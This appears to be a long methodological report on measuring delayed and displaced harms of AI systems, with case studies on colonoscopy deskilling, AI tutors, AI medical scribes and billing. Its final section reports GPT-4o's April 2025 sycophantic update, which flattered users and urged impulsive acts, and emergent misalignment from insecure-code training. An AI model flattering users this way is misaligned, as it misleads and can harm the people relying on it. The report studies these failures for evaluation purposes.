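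The fall was also uneven, with detection among the five female doctors dropping from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall decline. Among the 14 men it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could explain. The two centres with the highest initial rates declined most, which could be partly regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 against 0.062), so the growths they missed were probably less dangerous.

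### Attempts to find the same effect

A Norwegian trial tested what happens after the software has gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
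|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the original odds, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but both results are compatible with a smaller loss.

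The studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is removed. Their measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the software than without it. If they were largely ignoring it, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

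*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years at a Japanese centre that had detection software in half its rooms. Unassisted detection did not decline. However, Henry and East pointed out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) that doctors had found significantly fewer invasive cancers in the AI group. They suggested that the software might draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. If so, the target metric would be improving while harm grew outside it.

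The Japanese researchers answered in their *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, with 16 cancers in the AI group and 31 in the group without it. Because the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, too large for the software to make much difference, the researchers thought it more likely that the patients had differed in some unmeasured way. With groups of equal size, a gap of 15 is slightly more than twice the usual chance variation. That justifies counting cancers in the next trial, although it is not yet a reason to think the software causes any to be missed.

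### Pupils who lose the chatbot

Education often aims to prepare pupils to work without the tool. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of a GPT-4 tutor in a Turkish high school for *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The trial covered nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes and four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One version worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while the other gave guidance but withheld the answers.

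Pupils' practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot than with only books and notes, and 127% higher with the guided version. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The guided version largely avoided this loss. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". A school that judged the two tools by practice scores would have approved both.

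Later trials disagree about whether AI tutors help. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports on 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) covers two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils who were behind in maths used the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) covers 2,379 undergraduates at a large American university.

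| Trial | How students used the AI | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI | Teachers built it into half their maths lessons for eight weeks | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | It was one click away in remedial sessions, and gave hints instead of answers | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year |
| Liu and colleagues | It was available as part of the course | −0.37 in final grades |

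An effect of +0.26 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and one of −0.37 would move an average student down to about the 36th.

Withholding answers can't be the whole explanation, because Khanmigo withheld them and achieved little. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found that students preparing for an exam did better with unrestricted access to an AI tutor than when they had to read on their own first.

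The Tennessee result is probably better evidence about practice software than about AI. Half the pupils messaged the tutor on no more than a third of the days they practised, and the typical pupil did not ask it for anything in most exercises where they made a mistake. Their gains were about what one would expect from earlier research on Khan Academy without a tutor, and many pupils in the control group were using other maths software.

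What the AI replaced seems to matter more. In Sierra Leone, teachers made the AI part of the lesson. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 science and engineering students. Each instructor designed an AI tool for the class, and results improved in assessments taken without AI. In the trial by Liu and colleagues, students with the tutor became much less active in the course's online system, by 0.90 standard deviations, and may have skipped useful exercises. Part of that drop could be harmless if they were asking the tutor for things they would otherwise have looked up. The loss in grades is also less certain than the table suggests, because it comes from comparing sections of the same course. Across all courses, the loss was 0.29 and significant only at the 10% level.

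*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a second Tennessee experiment, which varied the structure directly and tested more than 6,000 pupils a week after they had practised. Pupils who had AI help and also had to master one exercise before starting the next showed the most promising results, though their gains were only marginally significant. The trials are consistent with the explanation that AI tutors help when students still do the work that teaches them and harm when they let students avoid it. But the trials differ in age group, subject, country and type of test, so this explanation remains a guess.

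### Taking the tool away on purpose

An organisation can test for lost skill by having people work temporarily without the AI. It should compare them with people who never had it, over the same weeks, because the Polish before-and-after comparison could not separate the effect of the software from that of the busier winter. If a lottery decides which agents get the bank's assistant, both groups can later handle the same old cases without help. Old cases have known answers, and mistakes on them don't harm customers.

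With 50 agents in each group, 20 cases per agent and success rates near 70%, the difference between the two groups' rates will typically vary by about two percentage points through chance alone. The true figure is somewhat higher because agents differ in skill. The bank should repeat the test a few weeks after removing the assistant. If the drop in success rate lasts only two days, agents need a refresher course, but a drop that lasts months may be a reason to limit how often they use the assistant.

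How much a loss matters depends on how often people work unaided. Suppose agents resolved 70% of cases before the launch, and now resolve 78% with the assistant and 62% without it. If *q* is the share of cases they handle without it, the net change in percentage points is:

8(1 − *q*) − 8*q* = 8 − 16*q*

With the assistant down 2% of the time, the bank is still 7.7 points ahead. The bank breaks even when agents handle half their cases alone. In Poland, the doctors worked without the software in 47% of examinations because the trial required it. For a hospital that used the software every day, the 22.4% would matter less than whether the assisted rate was really lower than the original rate.

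This average can be too reassuring. Outages may coincide with the busiest days, and an agent who has to check the assistant's answers needs the skill even when the assistant is working. For a pupil preparing for an exam that doesn't allow AI, *q* is 1, which is why *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* excluded classes whose exams allowed AI.

### Interrupted time series

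When the whole organisation starts using an AI system at once, an evaluator can look for delayed harm in a long run of regular counts. An interrupted time series fits one trend before the launch and another after it:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂Xₜ + β₃(*t* − *T*)Xₜ + εₜ

Here Yₜ is the count in month *t*, *T* is the last month before the launch, and Xₜ is 0 up to that month and 1 afterwards. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ the monthly trend before the launch. β₂ is the immediate jump, β₃ is the change in the trend, and εₜ is the count's deviation from the lines. The estimated effect *s* months after the launch is β₂ + β₃*s*.

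Suppose the bank counts card disputes for a year before its launch and a year after it, and a regression gives β₀ = 200, β₁ = 2, β₂ = −20 and β₃ = 5. Disputes were already rising by two a month. The launch cut them at first, but they then began rising by seven a month:

| Months since launch | Expected without the assistant | Fitted | Difference | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 226 | 211 | −15 | −15 |
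| 3 | 230 | 225 | −5 | −30 |
| 7 | 238 | 253 | +15 | 0 |
| 12 | 248 | 288 | +40 | +150 |

A three-month evaluation would show 30 disputes avoided, but a full year shows 150 added. A simple before-and-after comparison would also be wrong, because it would count the rise that was already under way as part of the assistant's effect.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued, which becomes less believable the further ahead the evaluator projects it. Like any before-and-after comparison, it also can't separate the effect of the launch from the effects of other events that month. The evaluator can reduce both problems by fitting the same equation to a region without the assistant and subtracting that region's jump and change of trend. Bad months tend to follow bad months, so the evaluator should use standard errors that allow for this.

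The centres in the Polish study contributed only about 60 examinations a week before the launch, too few for weekly figures to show whether detection fell when the software arrived or when screening stopped in January. With that many examinations, chance alone shifts a weekly detection rate by about six percentage points. Separating the effects of two events so close together would have taken many more centres.

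### How long to keep counting

Follow-up should last at least long enough for the slowest plausible kind of harm to appear. The bank can check its old records to see how long customers take to dispute a charge. If half of all disputes arrive within 30 days and 90% within 90 days, it should follow every customer for at least 90 days after their last chat, including those who used the assistant on the trial's final day.

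A bank that has to report after 30 days could double the count it has so far. That works only if the assistant has not changed the delay. An assistant that tells customers to wait for a temporary hold to clear has probably lengthened it, in which case doubling gives too low a figure.

Follow-up should also span any cycle that affects the outcome, such as a school year. Before the launch, the evaluator should choose the outcomes to measure and the date follow-up will end, because someone who can stop at any time may stop when the numbers look good. The evaluator can reasonably add a rule for extending follow-up, such as by six months if the monthly difference is still growing at the end.

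The evaluation should count everyone who started, including those who later left. In Tennessee, pupils left the remedial sessions once their maths improved, so dropping them would have removed the treated pupils who had benefited most. Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the sample. At the bank, dropping customers who close their accounts could have the opposite effect and hide harm, because they may be the ones the assistant served worst.

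Some outcomes take too long to wait for. Colonoscopy is supposed to prevent cancer years later, so trials count adenomas instead. Patients of doctors who find more adenomas are less likely to develop cancer later, probably because those doctors are more careful in general. Henry and East argue that AI may break this link by helping doctors find more tiny growths without making them more careful. No randomised trial has yet shown that using AI reduces cancer cases or deaths, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. A substitute measure that predicted the outcome before AI was introduced may no longer do so afterwards, so the evaluator has to check it again against the real outcome.

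Extra findings can also create burdens later. In a Taiwanese trial by Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, AI helped doctors find more tiny adenomas in one group of patients, and guidelines then required those patients to return sooner for another examination. An evaluation that ended on the day of the first procedure would have recorded only the benefit.

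### When the system changes before the results arrive

Suppose the bank updates its assistant every two months. By the time it has counted most of the disputes from version 1, customers are using version 3. The bank should therefore record which version each customer used and date every dispute by the chat that led to it. An April dispute about a February chat belongs to version 1, even though version 2 was running when the dispute arrived.

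It can also evaluate the service as a whole by comparing customers offered any version of the assistant with customers never offered it. This comparison won't identify which version is at fault, but it helps decide whether to have an assistant at all. The Tennessee trial used this approach. Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default in January 2026. Oreopoulos and Low compared message records from before and after the change and found that pupils used Khanmigo no more than before, so pooling the two versions was reasonable.

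An organisation can compare versions by assigning people to them at random. *StudentBench* (2026) did this with students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and added new AI tutors as they became available. A fair comparison of two tutors uses only students who entered while both were being assigned, because later students may differ from earlier ones. The bank could keep a small random group on version 1 until its disputes have arrived, provided version 1 has no known fault that would make this unsafe.

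Short trials can be repeated as an AI system is updated, but they cannot measure long-term effects. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 standard deviations among pupils revising for GCSE science exams, which pupils in England take at about 16. Almost a third of the pupils in the study did not take the final test, and the trial was too short to show what they would remember a year later.

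Withdrawal tests are less sensitive to updates because they measure people's skill rather than the system's performance. If the bank gives its agents a similar set of cases every quarter, a steady decline in their results would be worth investigating whichever version they had been using. An older trial can also remain relevant if the cause of the harm persists. The Turkish pupils used a 2023 model, but pupils have at least as much reason to copy from a newer model that answers more questions correctly.

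## Checking whether a reported gain is real: AI medical scribes

Longer follow-up does not expose a gain that exists only in the figures. If the bank's assistant files complaints under "general enquiries", the complaints count will look as good after two years as after two months. To catch this, an evaluator needs an audit measure, which is a second quantity that has to change if the gain is real and that nobody benefits from changing.

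### Two tests for the same pupils

The idea comes from research on school tests. When a school's reputation depends on one test, scores can rise faster than pupils' knowledge. Researchers call this score inflation. According to the education magazine Tes, Daniel Koretz did the first empirical study of it in the United States in 1991.

The usual check compares scores on the high-stakes test, which carries consequences, with scores on a test of similar material that carries few or none. If pupils know more, both scores should rise. In 1996–97 Chicago began holding its schools accountable for results in maths and reading. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, found that scores on the high-stakes test rose sharply, but younger pupils did no better on a low-stakes state test. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education and shifted their effort away from science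 and social studies, where less was at stake.

*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) explains how score inflation arises. It treats a test score ζ as a function of pupils' performance πᵢ on many separate elements, such as solving equations or reading graphs. An element's test weight, ∂ζ/∂πᵢ, is how much the score changes per unit change in performance on that element. Its inference weight is its importance to the subject the score is supposed to represent.

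Suppose a test is 80% algebra and 20% geometry, but the syllabus is split equally between them. A teacher moves lessons from geometry to algebra until pupils score 10 points higher in algebra and 10 points lower in geometry. The overall test score rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, although pupils' average mastery of the syllabus hasn't changed. An audit test that weighted the two topics equally would show no gain.

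Teachers can also coach pupils in the predictable features of a particular test, which raises the score without teaching the subject. One Massachusetts revision book advised pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on Pythagoras's theorem generally have whole-number answers. A pupil who knows only those ratios can't find the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 2 and 3.

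### Choosing an audit measure

Koretz and Béguin list several ways in which a separate audit test can mislead. Their warnings suggest five steps for choosing an audit measure for an AI system:

1. Work out what else must change if the gain is real, and by roughly how much.
2. Check that nobody gains by changing it, and that the AI system neither produces it nor learns from it.
3. Check that it covers the same ground as the target metric. Scores on a second maths test may stay flat because it covers different topics.
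4. Check that both measures include the same people and that those people take both equally seriously. Schools may excuse different pupils from each test, and pupils may not try hard on one that doesn't count.
5. Find out whether figures exist from before the launch. The US national assessment, which researchers often use as an audit test, covers only three grades and does not run every year.

The bank could use its card records, which show apparent double charges whether or not the customer complains. Suppose there are 1,000 of these a quarter. If the assistant is solving customers' problems, the share refunded within 30 days should hold steady or rise. If complaints fall while that share drops from 80% to 70%, 100 more customers a quarter are still waiting for their money after 30 days.

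When no suitable measure exists, Koretz and Béguin propose adding audit questions to the high-stakes test itself, some covering neglected parts of the syllabus and others presenting familiar material in an unfamiliar form. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials, where these questions often worked as expected on maths tests already known to have inflated scores. AI developers do something similar when they test a model on questions they kept out of its training.

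### What the scribes save

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician corrects and signs. Hospitals adopted scribes to reduce paperwork and burnout, and evaluators first judged them by those two outcomes. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* cites a study of 263 clinicians in which the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe.

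The time savings are more modest. In a 2026 study in *JAMA*, Lisa Rotenstein and colleagues compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not, at the same five US institutions. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, scribes reduced documentation time by 16 minutes a day (10%) and total time in the electronic record by 13 minutes (3%). Clinicians with scribes also saw 0.5 more patients a week.

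Total time in the record is a reasonable audit measure for documentation time. If clinicians had swapped writing notes for other work in the record, the total would not have fallen, but it fell by about four-fifths of the time saved on documentation. Record use outside working hours did not change significantly. Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, thinks the time saved is unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout. Scribes might make consultations less tiring, or clinicians might be enthusiastic about a new tool in its first month.

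AI scribes can also affect how long colleagues spend reading notes. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes a study in which scribes modestly reduced documentation time but made the notes longer. If the longer notes slow down colleagues who have no scribe, the comparison group is contaminated, and comparing the two groups will overstate the time saved.

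### How a fuller note becomes a higher bill

In the United States, payment for care depends partly on what the note contains. For an office visit, the clinician bills one of five levels, based on the complexity of the decisions or the time taken. Each level is worth a number of relative value units, which also determine many doctors' bonuses. According to *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026), a simple visit of about 15 minutes earns 1.30 units for the doctor's work and a complex one of about 45 minutes earns 2.80.

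Suppose a doctor adjusts a patient's diabetes medicine and reviews her blood pressure treatment. Writing the note from memory that evening, the doctor mentions only the diabetes. An AI scribe would include both, and the visit might then qualify for a higher billing level. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, point out that busy clinicians often leave out long-standing conditions, so the higher bill may be correct. But if the patient mentioned her blood pressure in passing and the doctor did nothing about it, billing for it would be upcoding, or charging for more complex care than the patient received.

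For hospital stays, the insurer instead pays a set price for each group of diagnoses, and a second diagnosis can move the stay into a more expensive group. Under Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to cover older people, extra diagnoses mainly raise the insurer's own income.

Dai and colleagues expect employers and workers to pay for higher bills through their premiums, and taxpayers to fund higher Medicare Advantage payments. Patients may also pay more themselves, since they are charged more for higher-level visits. According to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026), the accounting firm PwC predicts that employers' medical costs will rise 9% in 2027 and names AI documentation tools among the largest causes.

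If the hospital used to bill too little, it was bearing a cost that the scribe moves to the insurer, which is displacement. If the hospital now bills for more care than it gave, the overpayment is a side effect. Measuring documentation time and burnout would not detect either problem.

### Extra billing in San Francisco

Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied 1,565 physicians at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF), of whom 698 adopted a scribe. They used difference-in-differences on records from January 2023 to April 2025:

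| Change with a scribe | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Billing units per week | +1.81 | 0.86 to 2.75 |
| Visits per week | +0.80 | 0.05 to 1.56 |
| Billing units per visit | +0.04 | 0.02 to 0.07 |

Most of the extra billing probably came from extra visits. The visits in the analysis average about seven a week per physician, so an extra 0.04 units per visit adds about 0.3 units a week, or a sixth of the total increase. Even if adopters had twice as many visits, the higher billing per visit would explain less than a third of the increase.

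Insurers did not reject a larger share of the adopters' claims, but denials are a poor test of whether the bills were justified, because an insurer that questions a claim looks at the note, and the scribe drafted the note. Holmgren and colleagues leave open whether the increase came from more care, more accurate coding or upcoding. Physicians also chose whether to use a scribe, and those who did may have been planning to see more patients anyway.

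At Medicare's prices, 1.81 units a week is worth $3,044 a year per physician, or about $254 a month. Rotenstein and colleagues estimated $167 a month. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026), a news report on an analysis by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, reports that one health system gained far more, $1,004 a month. That result may be unusual, particularly if the system made other changes at the same time. The tools may also differ, since some scribes only write notes and others suggest billing codes.

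### Anaemia after childbirth

The insurers' most detailed evidence concerns hospital stays. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers for Blue Health Intelligence, an analytics organisation linked to those insurers. They looked at postpartum anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells that usually follows heavy bleeding in childbirth, and used blood transfusions as the audit measure. If more women were losing a lot of blood, more should need transfusions, and hospitals are unlikely to transfuse patients just to justify a billing code.

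They compared hospitals where the anaemia code had grown by more than 30% with all the others:

| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals, anaemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growing hospitals, transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals, anaemia code | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals, transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Wennberg and colleagues conclude that coding had changed much more than patients had. They describe transfusions in the fast-growing hospitals as relatively flat, although the rate rose by half, from 0.8% to 1.2%. But use of the anaemia code tripled over the same period.

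One insurer also audited maternity cases at a hospital system where use of the code had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions in two years, some of the fastest growth in the country. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met established clinical criteria for postpartum anaemia.

### How far the anaemia figures support the insurers

The figures are good evidence against a sudden epidemic of severe bleeding. They are weaker evidence of upcoding, because many women with anaemia don't need a transfusion. Even in the other hospitals, at most about one in seven women with the code had a transfusion. A hospital that started recording mild anaemia correctly would also report many more cases with few extra transfusions.

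The fast-growing hospitals also started from about half the rate of the others, as one would expect if they had been missing cases. Catching up could explain a rise from 4.0% to about 8%, but they went on to 12.3%. Transfusions offer a rough way to allow for differences in patients. The other hospitals recorded between seven and eight anaemia codes for every transfusion. Applying their ratio to the fast-growing hospitals gives this comparison:

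| Fast-growing hospitals | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia code, actual | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Anaemia code, expected from transfusions | 5.7% | 8.9% |

By this measure, the hospitals went from recording too little anaemia to recording too much. Of the 8.3-point rise, 3.2 points match the increase in transfusions, 1.7 make up for earlier under-coding, and 3.4 are excess. The calculation assumes that the other hospitals code correctly. If they also miss mild cases, some or all of the excess may reflect real anaemia.

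Another problem is that the hospitals were chosen by how much their use of the code grew. Any group chosen this way will show rapid growth, whatever caused it, and will include hospitals whose starting rate was low by chance. To test the effect of AI, the researchers would have had to sort the hospitals by when they adopted it, but they did not know which hospitals used it. They inferred a connection between AI and the growth from the timing, surveys and companies' press releases.

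The rise in complex admissions only loosely matches the timing of AI adoption. In the tenth of hospitals where complex admissions of all kinds grew fastest, their share rose from 46.8% in spring 2022 to 54.2% in late 2023 and 59.8% in early 2025. More than half of that rise came before 2024, when Wennberg and colleagues say early adopters began to use AI more significantly. They also cite research showing that hospitals billed for increasingly severe cases between 2012 and 2019, when humans did the coding.

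The audit of medical charts is more direct, but it covers one system that the insurer chose because its growth was extreme. If a fifth of the 23.5% were valid, about 4.7% of admissions had genuine, recorded anaemia, compared with at most 2.9% before, so even this hospital might have been missing cases earlier. The insurer's own obstetrician helped with the review. There was no matching audit of an ordinary hospital or of charts from before the rise, so nobody can tell how unusual a figure below 20% is.

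The insurers' public claims go further than this evidence. In the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs*, an official says that the patterns "point to AI-enabled coding", and the association estimates that about $2.3 billion in national spending may be connected to it. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports a later analysis that put the cost to the association's own member insurers at about $942 million over two years. Both estimates depend on attributing the higher codes to AI.

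### The hospitals' answer

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the higher codes mainly to sicker patients. Its standard index of illness severity in hospital patients rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. The population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and simpler treatments have moved out of hospitals, leaving hospitals with the harder cases. Changes to the coding rules also led clinicians to report more specific diagnoses.

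These explanations may account for much of the general rise in complex admissions, but not for the pattern in maternity care. An ageing population and new national rules would affect most hospitals, whereas the anaemia code tripled in one group and hardly changed in the other. The index is calculated partly from hospitals' own diagnosis codes, so it is not an independent check.

The association adds that insurers automatically reduce payments without reading the medical record, and that some have faced lawsuits over exaggerating how ill their own members are. It cites an official estimate that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage insurers. These points are a good reason to distrust insurers' figures as much as hospitals', but they don't show whether a particular anaemia code was correct.

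HFMA, an association for healthcare finance professionals, reported the more relevant reply, which is that the tools find conditions already in the medical record that staff had not documented properly. That would explain why the rate rose most at the hospitals where it started lowest, but not why fewer than 20% of the audited cases met the criteria, unless the criteria were too strict.

In private, the two sides agree more than their public statements suggest. Trang (2026) reported in the health publication *STAT News* on a meeting of investors, insurers and healthcare providers held by the Peterson institute. The institute's director, Caroline Pearson, said all three groups agreed that scribes increase coding intensity, which means billing for more complex care or more diagnoses. They still disagree about whether the higher codes are right.

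### Can billing data show that the care was more complex?

Aslim and colleagues side with the hospitals. They studied 1,868 physicians in a large academic health network that introduced Abridge's AI scribe in stages. After becoming eligible for the scribe, each physician had five or six more appointments a month and billed about three more visits at the top two levels. Their work units rose by about 35 a month. The paper reports this as a 21% increase, but 35 is about 15% of the starting average it gives, 226.8.

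The researchers conclude that the extra complex visits reflect care the doctors actually delivered, because the scribe captures each visit more fully. But they measure complexity by the level the doctor billed, which is the figure in dispute. A correct code and an inflated one would look the same in their data, and they report no chart review. Elsewhere in the paper, they write more cautiously that the shift "need not indicate upcoding", which is fair, though the shift is also compatible with upcoding.

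The mix of visits may not have changed much. In the six health systems Trilliant Health examined, between 53% and 73% of visits by established patients were at the top two levels in 2024. If the proportion was similar here, five or six ordinary extra appointments would include about three at those levels even if doctors coded visits as before.

These visits also don't account for the whole gain. Six extra visits at 2.80 units each would add 16.8 units. If three existing visits had also moved from 1.30 units to 2.80, that would add another 4.5, for a total of about 21 of the 35. The rest may come from procedures or other services, so the researchers would need to break it down before attributing it to more complex consultations.

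Trilliant Health's own study has a similar limitation. In the six health systems it covered, all of which had adopted scribes, the share of established patients' visits billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. The study had no comparison group, and the rules for choosing a level changed in 2021. Scribes became common only towards the end of the period, so they can't explain the early part of the rise.

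### What would settle the dispute

Reviewers have to compare the bills with evidence that neither the scribe nor the billing department produced. For postpartum anaemia, the obvious choice is haemoglobin, the blood's oxygen-carrying protein, which laboratories measure directly. Reviewers could apply the same clinical definition to every hospital, before and after it adopted AI. They would also need to check that each hospital had not started testing more women, since extra tests would find extra cases.

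The review must include patients without the code. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 mothers meet the definition, both before and after a hospital adopts AI, and the hospital's use of the code rises from 40 to 123:

| Per 1,000 deliveries | Before | After, if AI finds missed cases | After, if AI adds unjustified codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemic and coded | 38 | 95 | 40 |
| Anaemic but not coded | 62 | 5 | 60 |
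| Coded but not anaemic | 2 | 28 | 83 |
| Total coded | 40 | 123 | 123 |

The insurer's bill is identical in the last two columns. A review of the coded charts alone would show that 77% were valid in one column and 33% in the other, but it would miss the 62 women whose anaemia the hospital had previously overlooked. The hospitals' main argument rests on those women, so a review that omits them will not persuade the hospitals.

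The best evidence for office visits is the recording, which Trilliant Health and Dai and colleagues both suggest using to check notes or claims. Reviewers would listen to a random sample of visits and choose the correct billing level without seeing the note or the bill, or knowing whether the doctor used a scribe. If the level they choose has risen, care has become more complex. If it has stayed the same while the billed level has risen, reviewers would still need to find out whether doctors used to bill too low or now bill too high.

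Doctors without a scribe have no recordings, but an experiment could record visits in both groups, with patients' consent, and give the drafted notes only to doctors chosen by lottery. If each group had 400 visits, and 10% were billed too high in one group and 15% in the other, the difference would be about twice the usual chance variation. The reviewers would have to arrange the sample in advance, because the network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps its recordings for only 30 days.

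A University of Minnesota study, due to finish in December 2026, uses national Medicare claims to compare clinicians before and after their health systems adopted scribes (McDill, 2026, *New research study will provide the first rigorous, nationwide evidence*). Unlike Wennberg and colleagues, the researchers will relate billing to adoption itself. They plan to estimate how much total spending changes and how much of that change comes from additional visits rather than more intensive coding. Because claims contain the codes but not the consultations, the study can estimate what the extra coding costs but not how much of it is justified.

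## Testing a model for behaviour that shifts outside its evaluations

In the dispute over scribes, costs move between organisations. Harm can also move within a single model's behaviour. Training rewards only part of that behaviour, and evaluations often check the same part. Harm can then appear in the rest, including the model's answers to questions nobody thought to test and its conduct when a task has a loophole.

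### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

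OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

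The combined model then went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not track sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing | Whatever experienced staff noticed while using the model | Some testers found it slightly "off" |
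| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

Testers were uneasy about the update, but the figures were good, and OpenAI launched it because users had reacted well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

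OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

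### What would have caught it

Because OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in both training and the A/B test, the test was very unlikely to reveal problems caused by the training. A model that has learned to earn more approval will probably also win side-by-side comparisons, so none of these figures could serve as an audit measure.

OpenAI needed no extra resources to get the testers' warning. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is more forgiving. He points out that slightly strange models are common, that their strangeness is hard to describe exactly, and that OpenAI probably had hundreds of favourable signals to weigh against the testers' feeling. Whether an uneasy tester should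 be able to stop a launch depends on how often testers are uneasy about models that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI has not published that figure.

A less burdensome rule would be to run a specific test whenever a tester feels uneasy about a model. For example, OpenAI could have written 1,000 prompts in which a user states something false or proposes something unwise, and counted how often the old and new models went along with it. If the share had risen from 10% to 15%, the difference would have been more than three times its standard error. Judging all 2,000 responses at two minutes each would take one person about 67 hours. An AI judge would be much faster, and people could check a sample of its judgments. The test might have delayed the launch by a few days.

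OpenAI also had good reason to look for this fault. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. A company with such a document already has a list of areas where unmeasured harm might appear, and can check which of them no evaluation covers.

A test with single prompts might still have missed part of the problem. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Lambert notes that testing such features requires invented users with their own histories, and no set of them could represent every real user.

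### Narrow training that changes behaviour elsewhere

GPT-4o became more agreeable after OpenAI rewarded it for pleasing users, a change that is easy to understand in hindsight. Other changes are harder to predict. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment and later published the work in *Nature*.

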